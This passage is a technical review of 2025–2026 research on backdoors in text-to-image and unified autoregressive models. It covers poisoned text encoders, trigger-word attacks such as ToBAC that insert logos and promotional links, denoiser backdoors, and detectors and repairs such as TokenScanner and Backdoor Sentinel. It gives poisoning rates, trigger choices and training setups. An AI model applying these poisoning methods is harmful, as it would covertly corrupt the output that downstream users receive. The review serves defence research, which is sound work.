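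On ordinary prompts, the clean model's images score oddly low with their own captions, at 15.03, when other studies report 26 to 31. A score of 15 is typical of an image paired with unrelated text. Li and colleagues report similarly low values in *TWIST*, and Chen and colleagues followed its metrics, so both may have used the same unusual procedure. If that procedure compares images with the wrong captions, the score would stay near 15 however much damage an attack did. The main evidence that the model still works is therefore FID, which rose from 24.46 to at most 26.04.

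### Training 11 million parameters instead of 5.6 billion

Training T5 in full takes far more memory than most graphics cards have. Chen and colleagues therefore propose MELT, which keeps the encoders' weights fixed and trains low-rank adapters (LoRAs) in their attention and feed-forward layers. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. For a 1,280 by 1,280 weight matrix, a rank-4 adapter has 2 × 1,280 × 4 = 10,240 numbers, compared with 1.64 million in the full matrix.

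MELT trains 6.32 million parameters to swap an object (99% success), 8.06 million to change a style (100%) or action (77%), and 11.4 million to replace the whole picture (99%). These success rates are within about a percentage point of those from full training. The claim that it needs "fewer than 0.2%" of the parameters is based on the total for all three encoders, and the 11.4 million used for whole pictures is slightly over 0.2% of that total. For object swaps, the adapter has 0.9% as many parameters as CLIP-G, the only encoder it changes.

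The saving is mostly in memory, because each training step still runs the complete encoder. Even so, it makes the size of newer encoders much less of an obstacle.

On SDXL, MELT replaced the whole picture 94.23% of the time, and full training did so 90.38% of the time. These figures match 49 and 47 successes out of 52, a difference of two images.

### One encoder is enough in FLUX.1

Li and colleagues also tried TWIST's edit on FLUX.1. They changed only T5, and "dog" produced a cat 95% of the time. CLIP-L was still clean, but in FLUX.1 it contributes only the summary vector, which evidently wasn't enough to make the generator draw a dog. Which encoder to edit thus depends on the generator. Editing CLIP-G can swap an object in Stable Diffusion 3, but FLUX.1 has no CLIP-G and takes its detailed description from T5.

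The evidence is limited to this one pair of trigger and target. FID rose by 3.27, from 29.48 to 32.75, compared with at most 1.14 in the four Stable Diffusion versions that Li and colleagues tested. TWIST's usual setting, the seventh layer, was chosen for CLIP, which has 12 layers. T5-XXL has 24, so using another layer might raise FID less.

An attacker can also change the encoders' source code and leave all their weights unchanged. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes such an attack on Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, which modifies CLIP and, where present, T5. When a gate in the added code opens, the code adds a fixed shift to the encoder's internal vectors, which steers the picture towards content such as violence. The added code resembles BAGM's extra lines after the tokenizer, but it acts inside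 the encoder. Comparing the weight files with the originals would show no difference, so a defender would have to check the code too.

### Can an attacker still edit attention?

EvilEdit relies on each key and value matrix in cross-attention receiving the same trigger embedding at every step. In joint attention, this holds at most for the input to the first layer. Later layers receive text vectors that already contain information from the image, so there is no single trigger vector to put into EvilEdit's formula. An attacker could instead train the matrices on many examples, but would lose EvilEdit's speed.

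This is inferred from the architecture rather than tested. Li and colleagues, Chen and colleagues and *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* all tested EvilEdit only on models with a U-Net and cross-attention. Its effectiveness is already uncertain on SDXL, the largest of these, where Li and colleagues measured a success rate of 13% and Chen and colleagues measured 46%. Chen and colleagues measured 100% on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

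The comparison on SDXL may not have been fair. Chen and colleagues list 19.3 million edited parameters for both SDXL and the smaller model, but the key and value matrices in SDXL's 70 cross-attention layers hold about 341 million. Either they copied the number from the smaller model, or they edited only a small part of SDXL, which would help explain the lower success rate. Li's test probably had a set-up problem too, because the clean SDXL had an FID of 83 there, compared with 18.65 in Chen's.

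### Detection gets harder on transformer denoisers

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics* tested three detectors on the poisoned-encoder attack in two generators with transformer denoisers. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has joint attention and three encoders. PixArt-α has separate cross-attention layers and uses only T5. The table gives the share of prompts that each detector classified correctly, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 for comparison:

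| Detector | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PixArt-α | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 62.0% | 52.5% | 42.2% |
| NaviT2I | 88.0% | 85.5% | 83.8% |
| NDDL | 98.2% | 92.3% | 91.2% |

NDDL, the study's own detector, still outperformed the others, but it made nearly five times as many errors on Stable Diffusion 3.5 as on version 1.5. It needed little adaptation because it can take its attention measurements from joint attention. It did about as well on PixArt-α, which uses cross-attention, as on Stable Diffusion 3.5, so joint attention is probably not the main cause of the extra errors.

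Triggers were also harder to find on Stable Diffusion 3.5 than on version 1.5. NDDL's rate of identifying the whole trigger in triggered prompts fell from 96% to 87.5%, and NaviT2I's fell from 93.3% to 75.5%.

The study doesn't specify which of Stable Diffusion 3.5's encoders were poisoned. If it was only one, the results of Chen and colleagues suggest that many triggered prompts would have produced ordinary pictures, and a detector that labeled those prompts clean would have been marked wrong. The test also leaves out T2IShield and every backdoor in the denoiser. A good result against an encoder backdoor triggered by a Cyrillic letter is weak evidence of how well a detector would handle a subtler attack on the same model.

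### The newest generators return to one encoder

The models in these studies are no longer the best that people can download. In a May 2026 ranking based on users' votes, reproduced in lmlearning.cn's *Text-to-Image Arena 文生图模型排行榜* (2026), the leading open model was Qwen-Image-2512 with 1,139 points. FLUX.1 dev had 970 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had 939. A 200-point gap means that voters would prefer the higher-ranked model's picture about three times out of four.

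Qwen-Image encodes prompts with Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that can also process images. Z-Image, the next open model in that ranking, uses a smaller Qwen language model. FLUX.2, which the University of Virginia's *image generation guide* places in the leading open family, replaced CLIP with the language model Mistral Small. The use of several encoders may therefore turn out to be brief.

When a generator has only one text encoder, an attacker no longer has to overcome clean ones. The encoder in these generators is much larger than CLIP, but the results for MELT and TWIST suggest that size alone gives little protection, and TWIST's editing method was originally developed for language models. None of the attacks above was tested on these three generators, so it is still unknown how easily they can be backdoored.

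### Text and image in one stream

Some models dispense with the separate text encoder and denoiser altogether. A unified autoregressive model turns pictures into tokens from a fixed list, much as a tokenizer does with text, and one transformer predicts text and image tokens in order:

p(x) = Π p(x_i | all earlier tokens)

Such a model has no encoder file that an attacker could replace. But everything it generates becomes part of the input for what it generates next, which gives a backdoor a new way to spread. *Token by Token, Compromised* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) exploits this in an attack called ToBAC. In one example, the word "tasty" makes the model draw a McDonald's logo, and the logo's tokens then make it write a promotional message with a link.

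ToBAC has two versions. In the first, the attacker only supplies training data. One set of examples pairs prompts containing the trigger with pictures that include a logo or symbol, and another pairs the same pictures with the attacker's text. When the attack targeted only images, it used 100 poisoned pairs in a training set of 10,000. In the second version, the attacker controls the training. A frozen teacher model receives a prompt that names the target, such as "a bus shelter with a McDonald's poster", while the student model receives the prompt with the trigger. Training brings the student's probabilities for each image token closer to the teacher's, and a further loss links the resulting picture to the attacker's text.

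Braun and colleagues attacked two models, LIQUID and Janus-Pro, and tested them on 1,000 real users' prompts. The table shows how often both the picture and the text contained the target:

| Version | Trigger and target | LIQUID | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | "Proud", rainbow flag | 48.4% | 90.3% |
| Poisoned data | "Freedom", anarchy symbol | 57.2% | 78.8% |
| Poisoned data | "Smart", pear logo | 28.3% | 20.3% |
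| Controlled training | "Proud", rainbow flag | 57.8% | 35.0% |
| Controlled training | "Cool", smoking | 65.1% | 39.4% |
| Controlled training | "Tasty", McDonald's | 43.3% | 41.1% |

These rates are mostly lower than those for poisoned text encoders, but the triggers are everyday words and the prompts are more varied. When Braun and colleagues attacked only the images, the average success rate was 57.8% with a Greek omicron as the trigger and 52.5% with ordinary words. The target appeared without the trigger in at most 3.2% of pictures.

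Surprisingly, poisoned data worked better than controlled training on Janus-Pro. This may be because the two versions used different pictures and training times, with five passes through the data for the poisoned-data version and one for the other. The success of the poisoned-data version doesn't show that an attacker could do the same by posting pictures online. Poisoning one per cent of a small set used to fine-tune a finished model takes 100 pictures, whereas poisoning one per cent of a billion web images would take ten million.

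A comparison confirmed that the backdoor reaches the text through the picture. When the attacker instead trained the text to respond directly to "proud", joint success with poisoned data fell from 48.4% to 14.8% on LIQUID and from 90.3% to 22.7% on Janus-Pro. Linking the text to arbitrary pictures worked better than this direct training, but also activated the backdoor on 11% to 13% of prompts without the trigger.

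This dependence on the picture suggests a defence for developers who train on data they can't fully check. They can use each picture-caption pair in both directions, so that the model learns to describe the picture as well as draw it. The model is then trained to produce two conflicting texts from the poisoned picture, its triggered caption and the attacker's message. On LIQUID, this reduced joint success from 57.2% to 2.4% for "freedom" and from 48.4% to zero for "proud". The defence breaks only the link to the text, so the trigger can still change the picture, and it doesn't help when the attacker controls the training.

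## 2025–2026: what an implant changes elsewhere in the model, and how it is removed

Attack papers usually measure harm to ordinary prompts with FID and CLIP score, computed over thousands of captions on varied subjects. Most attacks hardly change these scores. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) instead tested prompts about the backdoor's target and found clear damage for some targets.

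### Black and white photos that come out in colour

Chen and Zhu poisoned the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the target-attribute attack of Struppek and colleagues. As intended, a single trigger character in the prompt turned the picture into a black and white photo. But when the prompt was "a black and white photo of a cat", without the trigger, the poisoned model drew the cat in colour.

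To measure the effect, they combined 20 subjects, such as a woman, a city and a robot, with six phrases for the style, such as "grayscale photo". For comparison, they combined the same subjects with six neutral phrases, such as "studio photo". This gave 120 prompts near the target and 120 controls, none of them with the trigger. Their set of measures, SEMAD, has two parts. The first compares the embeddings that the clean and poisoned encoders give for the same prompt x:

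drift = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_poisoned(x))

The second measure compares how well the two models' pictures match the prompt. Both models start from the same noise, and a separate, clean copy of CLIP scores each picture against the prompt. The measure is the poisoned model's score minus the clean model's.

When the target was black and white photos, prompts near the target drifted 9.43 times as far on average as the controls. The ratio was 3.17 for blurry photos and 1.50 for a dog. A ratio can look large because the controls barely moved. If the controls drifted by 0.02, which would match the average similarity of 0.98 that Struppek and colleagues measured on ordinary captions, the prompts near the black and white target drifted by about 0.19.

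The pictures follow the same order. For the black and white backdoor, similarity between text and image fell by about 0.10 on the worst prompts, a third of the clean model's usual 0.30. The two groups of prompts differed by a statistically significant amount (t = −3.61). If each of the 240 prompts counts once, the gap is about half a standard deviation, which is small enough that many black and white prompts probably still worked.

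The difference was not significant for the dog (t = 0.21). Chen and Zhu argue that the average hides severe failures for a few prompts, but their figures only weakly support this. Among the worst 10%, prompts about dogs lost at least 0.0185 and controls at least 0.0126. Among the worst 1%, the controls did slightly worse than the prompts about dogs.

### How the distortion spreads

Why would a style suffer when nobody has typed the trigger? Chen and Zhu start from the drift vector, which is the poisoned encoder's embedding minus the clean one's:

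Δf(x) = f_poisoned(x) − f_clean(x)

For a prompt that lies a small step δ away from the target x₀, a first-order approximation gives

Δf(x₀ + δ) ≈ Δf(x₀) + Jδ

J is the Jacobian of the drift, the matrix describing how the drift changes from one prompt to the next. Training pulls triggered prompts towards the target, while the utility loss holds ordinary prompts in place. Chen and Zhu therefore reason that the target moves little and the space around it must deform to take in the triggered prompts. The first term is then small, so most of the drift near the target comes from Jδ.

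Text can't change by arbitrarily small steps, so they estimate the size of J from pairs of similar prompts, such as the same subject with "grayscale photo" and "monochrome photo":

g = average of ‖Δf(x_i) − Δf(x₀)‖ / ‖f_clean(x_i) − f_clean(x₀)‖

Suppose the clean embeddings of two such prompts are 4 apart. If poisoning shifts both by (1, 0), g is 0 because their drift is the same. If it shifts only one of them that way, g is 1/4. A high g means that poisoning has moved similar prompts relative to one another. Chen and Zhu found higher values near the black and white target than among the controls. The differences in drift near that target also lay mostly along two directions, while those for the dog were spread over more.

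A style may be more vulnerable because it isn't tied to one subject. "Black and white" probably adds much the same direction to the embedding of a cat, a bridge or a cake, so a distortion along that direction would affect all three. An experiment on an image encoder also fits the idea that an attack affects concepts near its target more than the target itself. When the attack pulled pictures towards a lorikeet, other birds drifted slightly further than the lorikeet did.

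The analysis describes the pattern of damage better than its cause. It doesn't explain why the poisoned model fails to follow requests for black and white rather than, for example, applying them too strongly.

### What the averages leave out

Chen and Zhu blame the good scores in attack papers on "global averaging". Suppose 1% of the test captions ask for a black and white photo, and each loses 0.10 in similarity. The average falls by 0.001, for example from 0.300 to 0.299. The loss would be at least as hard to see in FID.

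This explains a hidden loss, but not every number. Chen and Zhu also quote a result from the earlier work, a fall from about 0.30 to 0.28 on ordinary prompts. That fall is too large to come from a few damaged styles, and the controls in Chen and Zhu's own work hardly changed.

It is also unclear how much of the damage comes from the backdoor and how much from retraining. Struppek and colleagues found that an encoder retrained without a backdoor had nearly the same small losses in FID and accuracy as a poisoned one. Chen and Zhu fine-tuned a clean encoder for comparison and saw little change, but they tested it on general prompts and did not check whether the model could still generate black and white photos.

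The claim that clean prompts are unharmed therefore holds fairly well for a backdoor that draws a dog, but poorly for one that changes the style. It also depends on the method. When the attacker adjusted only the vector of one new token, black and white prompts scored almost the same as before. An attacker who wants to change the style without being noticed thus has reason to avoid retraining the encoder.

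### A small part of the denoiser is enough

Backdoors in the denoiser can be much smaller than the attacks of 2023 suggested. BadT2I, one of those attacks, trained all 860 million of the denoiser's parameters. *BadBlocks* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared clean and backdoored denoisers and found that the weights of the normalization layers, which rescale the signal between other layers, had changed most on average, followed by those of the convolutional layers and then those of the transformer blocks, which contain cross-attention.

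Wu and colleagues implanted a backdoor by training only about 18 million of the denoiser's parameters and freezing nearly everything else. This is better evidence of which layers matter than a large average change, which doesn't show that a layer is necessary. The denoiser shrinks its internal picture and then enlarges it, and the trained parameters were all in the enlarging half, where the final block mattered most. With triggers such as an invisible character or a Greek letter, the attack succeeded at least 99.8% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Realistic Vision 4.0, a customised model.

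FID on version 1.5 rose from 17.98 to 18.78, or about 4%. Wu and colleagues say that training the whole denoiser at the same poisoning rate raised FID by 73%. Zhai and colleagues had trained the whole denoiser with almost no change in FID, but they used a loss that kept the denoiser close to a clean copy. The difference between 4% and 73% probably reflects the absence of that loss as much as the number of weights trained.

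The comparison of training requirements is even less reliable. Wu and colleagues report that training on 20,000 samples with an A40 graphics processor took 1.4 hours and 5.6 GB of memory for BadBlocks, against 7.5 hours and 18.5 GB for BadT2I. But they also list 3.2 hours for the poisoned text encoder, although Struppek and colleagues had trained one on about as many captions in under two minutes. The low memory requirement matters more, because it makes it possible to train a denoiser on an ordinary gaming card. Wu and colleagues say an RTX 3060 is enough.

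They also expect the attack to evade detectors such as T2IShield, which average attention maps over the whole denoiser, because the many unchanged blocks would mask the few changed ones. This argument is only partly convincing, because a backdoor that replaces the picture should alter the maps in unchanged blocks too.

In *STEDiff*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a similar concentration in both weights and time. During backdoor training, unusually large gradients build up in certain weights, and only some of the denoising steps contribute much. The STEBA attack exploits this and is up to 15 times as fast as ordinary backdoor training, with 82% less graphics memory. Their detector, STEDF, looks for the same concentration in the weights and for irregularities across time steps. Its detection rate is 99.8% in the best case, but that figure doesn't measure how often it wrongly flags clean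 models.

Both results show that changing a few weights is enough to implant a backdoor. An attacker who trains the whole model will still change weights throughout it, so a defender can't inspect only the most likely layers.

### Scanning the whole vocabulary

Detectors from previous years work only when someone types the trigger. *TokenScanner* searches for the trigger in advance by trying every token in CLIP's vocabulary on a LoRA. It relies on how training encodes a trigger in the weights.

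Take a key or value matrix to which the LoRA adds a change ΔW. At each training step, the matrix receives the trigger's embedding h_i and an error signal δ_i, and the gradient is δ_i h_iᵀ. The trigger's embedding varies with the rest of the caption, but most of it, h̄, stays the same. Over many steps with learning rate η, the changes add up to roughly

ΔW ≈ −η (Σ δ_i) h̄ᵀ

This has the same form as EvilEdit's edit, so the LoRA affects any other token in proportion to that token's overlap with h̄. A trigger such as "fashion" can therefore strengthen the response to "fashionable", which helps explain why tokens close to the trigger often set off the backdoor too.

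The scanner places each token in four short templates and measures how strongly the LoRA responds. A backdoor should make a few tokens stand out, so the score for the denoiser is the sum of the top five responses divided by the sum of the top twenty. For example, five responses of 10 followed by fifteen of 1 give 50/65, or 0.77, whereas twenty equal responses give 0.25. When the LoRA also changes the text encoder, the scanner looks for the token whose embedding has moved furthest. The scan takes at most 3.4 seconds because it doesn't generate any images.

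The scanner caught 96.6% of 840 backdoored LoRAs and wrongly flagged 11% of 840 harmless ones. These false alarms are mostly by design, since the threshold is set so that 10% of known harmless LoRAs exceed it. A user can check a flag by trying the words the scanner suggests. The top five suggestions included a token from the real trigger for 99.4% of the backdoored LoRAs.

The method can fail when the trigger affects too many tokens. On two newer generators, it worked for every trigger tested except the string "pass=9071". That string raised the scores of more than 900 tokens, so the top five no longer stood out. Comparing a much larger group of tokens solved the problem, but a defender wouldn't know in advance to do that.

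### The same idea with the original model at hand

A second version of the scanner judges individual prompts and also works on complete models. It subtracts the weights of the clean original from those of the suspicious copy and treats the difference like a LoRA. For the text encoder, it runs both versions on the prompt and measures how far apart their embeddings are. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that it and four earlier detectors caught:

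| Attack | NaviT2I | SET | DAA-S | GrainPS | TokenScanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned encoder, whole prompt | 100% | 94.4% | 100% | 58.2% | 100% |
| EvilEdit | 32.2% | 34.2% | 26.6% | 20.2% | 99.6% |
| Sentence pattern | 37.8% | 65.8% | 50.8% | 19.4% | 100% |
| SemBD | 27.6% | 18.2% | 35.0% | 2.4% | 100% |
| MasqLoRA, object | 52.4% | 17.8% | 5.8% | 12.4% | 69.0% |

Across all 15 attacks in the test, TokenScanner flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts and NaviT2I flagged 10.3%. Although the test comes from work on a competitor to the four older detectors, the poor results of NaviT2I and GrainPS on SemBD are plausible because both test only one or two words of a prompt at a time. GrainPS's figure for EvilEdit is far from the 90.6% that Xu and colleagues reported in their own study.

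TokenScanner has a large advantage over the other four because it has access to the original model. The complete models in this test were mostly ordinary copies of Stable Diffusion with a backdoor added, so nearly any difference from the original was the backdoor. MasqLoRA is a fairer test of detection when a file also contains harmless changes. Its LoRAs have a harmless activation word that calls up whatever the LoRA was made to draw, and this word also produces a strong response. When the harmless prompts included the activation word, TokenScanner caught only 69% of the triggered prompts for objects and 76% for styles.

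### Removing a trigger that the defender knows

After finding the trigger, a defender still has to make the model ignore it. *T2IShield* did this in 2024 with concept editing. Two studies from 2025 tried other methods on BadT2I's backdoors, and both assume the trigger is known.

Jha, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning*, start by generating many pictures with the trigger and many without it. The difference between the two averages in the denoiser's outputs shows where in the picture the trigger acts. For a new picture, the method marks the places that resemble this difference, with one mask m_p for strong effects and another, m_s, for weaker ones around them. It then mixes the poisoned version h_p with a clean version h_c:

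result = h_p (1 − m_p)(1 − m_s) + α h_c m_p + ½ α h_c m_s

and blurs the result slightly. Jha and colleagues report that this removed the pixel backdoor, a patch in the top left corner, from 100% of the pictures.

The formula can't be quite right as written. Where only the second mask applies, it removes the poisoned version completely and adds the clean one at half strength, although the text describes a gentle blend of the two. More fundamentally, the mixing requires a clean version of the picture, but a defender who knows the trigger can get one by deleting the trigger from the prompt, and then no longer needs the mixture. The quality score of 0.70 in the study's abstract measures how good the pictures look, not how well they match their prompts.

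*Sealing The Backdoor* (2025) repairs the weights instead. It uses the poisoned model as both teacher and student, giving the teacher a prompt without the trigger and the student the same prompt with it. The student is trained to match the teacher's noise estimates and attention maps, so it learns to ignore the trigger. This works without a clean original model because the poisoned one still behaves well on ordinary prompts. Struppek and colleagues had used nearly the same training to remove a text encoder's learned response to homoglyphs. *Sealing The Backdoor* reports removing pixel backdoors in 100% of cases and style backdoors in 93%.

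Style backdoors were harder to remove here, and Chen and Zhu's results suggest that erasing the trigger may not be enough. If poisoning has distorted how the encoder handles prompts for black and white photos, erasing the trigger won't fix that, because those prompts never contained it. Chen and Zhu did not test this on a repaired encoder. They propose training the whole encoder back towards a clean reference on many kinds of prompts, but anyone who has a clean reference could usually install it instead, which is easier.

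### Repair from one flagged prompt

A repair that doesn't require knowing the trigger would be far more useful. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang and colleagues describe one for a company that has unknowingly built its service on a poisoned model. An outside auditor finds a suspicious prompt, and the company repairs the model without identifying which words trigger the backdoor.

The auditor sees only the denoiser's noise estimates, not the weights. On a harmless prompt, the estimate changes smoothly from one step to the next, but a trigger makes it jump. The detector flags a prompt when the squared difference between two consecutive estimates exceeds a limit, which it sets separately for each step from 500 clean prompts. Averaged over five attacks, it classified 86% of prompts correctly, compared with 75% for the detector NaviT2I, but its accuracy on the EvilEdit attack was only 74%. The limits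 must come from images made with the same guidance factor as the suspicious image, because a different factor changes the size of the estimates.

For the repair, a language model writes 100 longer versions of the flagged prompt, keeping the original words so that the trigger survives. For each version, the poisoned model makes a bad picture, and a second generator, which must be able to draw the flagged prompt correctly, makes a clean one. The company then trains its model to denoise the clean picture under the triggered prompt, while a second loss pushes the model's noise estimates for the two pictures apart. Training covers only the denoising steps in which the jumps occur, which are the first 20% for BadT2I and the first 60% for EvilEdit. The repair takes 50 training steps, or about three minutes on an A100 processor.

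The table compares this with ReFACT and UCE, the two editing methods that T2IShield used. Each cell gives the attack's success rate, then FID on prompts without the trigger. FID is measured here against pictures from a clean model, so the values aren't comparable with those in other studies.

| Attack | Before repair | ReFACT | UCE | Backdoor Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, single token | 100%, 39.3 | 0.5%, 39.4 | 0.8%, 128.5 | 0%, 43.5 |
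| BadT2I, sentence | 100%, 41.2 | 74.5%, 41.2 | 0.1%, 46.7 | 0%, 46.6 |
| EvilEdit | 46.8%, 36.3 | 37.3%, 36.8 | 0.6%, 112.4 | 4%, 44.4 |
| Personalization | 92.9%, 54.8 | 81.7%, 54.8 | 91.4%, 73.3 | 2%, 35.1 |

ReFACT does almost no harm to the model but removes only the single-token trigger. This agrees with the 2024 test, in which it did very well on short triggers. UCE stops EvilEdit but severely damages the model. EvilEdit had made "beautiful dog" produce a zebra, and UCE then gave the phrase the meaning of an empty prompt, so it still doesn't produce a dog.

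*Backdoor Sentinel* removes the backdoor in every case, but FID worsens by four to eight points for three of the four attacks. FID improves only for personalization, which had damaged the model most to begin with. This one improvement is why the average FID gets slightly better, from 42.9 to 42.4.

Wang and colleagues justify the repair by saying that a company that replaces the poisoned model loses whatever its own fine-tuning had added. Their main test doesn't measure whether the repair preserves those additions. The poisoned models were versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the second generator was the clean Stable Diffusion 1.4, so a company in that position could install the clean model instead. With a customised model, the company's own style would also worsen FID measured against a standard generator. The study used the same second generator to repair SDXL, so it doesn't have to match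 the poisoned model.

None of the repaired models had a poisoned text encoder, and in models that do, the method may spoil ordinary prompts. A poisoned encoder gives a triggered prompt almost the same embedding as an ordinary prompt for the target. If the company retrains the denoiser to draw a boat from the embedding of a white teapot, people who ask for a white teapot may get a boat, so it is better to repair the encoder itself.

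### Comparing the file with the original

If a model is described as using a standard text encoder, a much simpler check is to compare the encoder file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with that of the official file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a match means for all practical purposes that the encoder is the original.

The user learns much less from a mismatch. CompVis' encoder file stores each weight in four bytes. Saving the weights in two bytes each halves the file size and changes the hash, but the encoder works as before. The next step is therefore to subtract one set of weights from the other. Rounding alone leaves tiny differences throughout the weights. TWIST's edit leaves a clear difference in one matrix and none in the rest, which would be hard to explain as an accident. The training used by Struppek and colleagues can change any of the weights,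 but harmless fine-tuning can too, so in that case the subtraction shows only that somebody has retrained the encoder.

A user who doesn't need the supplied encoder's changes can replace it with the official one without investigating it first. This is easy in Stable Diffusion 1.x, where the encoder is a separate file. The swap removes every backdoor that is only in the encoder, whatever its trigger, and repairs any semantic drift. It also disables the split backdoor of *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models*, although half of that backdoor stays in the denoiser and would work again with the matching encoder.

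Replacing the text encoder does not remove BadT2I, EvilEdit or BadBlocks, which do not modify the encoder. For those, the user has to compare or replace the denoiser, and replacing it means giving up most of the downloaded model. Comparing weights does not help when the attacker has altered the program code around them, as in BAGM's attack on the tokenizer. In generators with several encoders, such as Stable Diffusion 3, the user has to check or replace all of them.

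The check is weakest for the models people have the most reason to download, those that do something the original can't. An encoder that has learned anime terms is supposed to differ from OpenAI's, and replacing it with the official one discards what it learned. A user could measure how far the embeddings of many ordinary words and styles have moved, as Chen and Zhu's drift score does, and look for changes unrelated to anime. Nobody has tested this as a detector, and it might miss a backdoor tied to an anime term, much as MasqLoRA's triggers are hard to tell from its activation words.

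Some models have no trusted original to compare them with. A customised model may be made from several others whose makers didn't record their sources, and a new generator has only its developer's release. If that release contains the backdoor, comparing the model with it won't reveal the backdoor.

### What people download

Files on sharing sites are usually customised. *TokenScanner* cites an examination of 10,000 image-generation checkpoints that Hugging Face published in June 2026, in which more than 70% were based on LoRAs. Some developers, including the split backdoor's targets, also take the text encoder and the denoiser from different sources. An attacker can also add a backdoor to someone else's LoRA. One version of PoisonLoRA, an attack in *TokenScanner*'s test, does this by editing the existing weights, so the LoRA still does what its users want.

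Experiments on models that researchers poisoned themselves can't show how many of the files in circulation contain a backdoor. *TokenScanner* comes closest, because the 840 LoRAs it treats as harmless were popular files from public sharing sites. The scanner flagged about 92 of them. *TokenScanner* counts these as false alarms because it assumes that popular LoRAs are harmless. Most of them probably are false alarms, since the threshold was bound to flag about a tenth of any such collection. To be certain, someone would have to generate pictures from each of the 92 files using the suspicious words and inspect the results.
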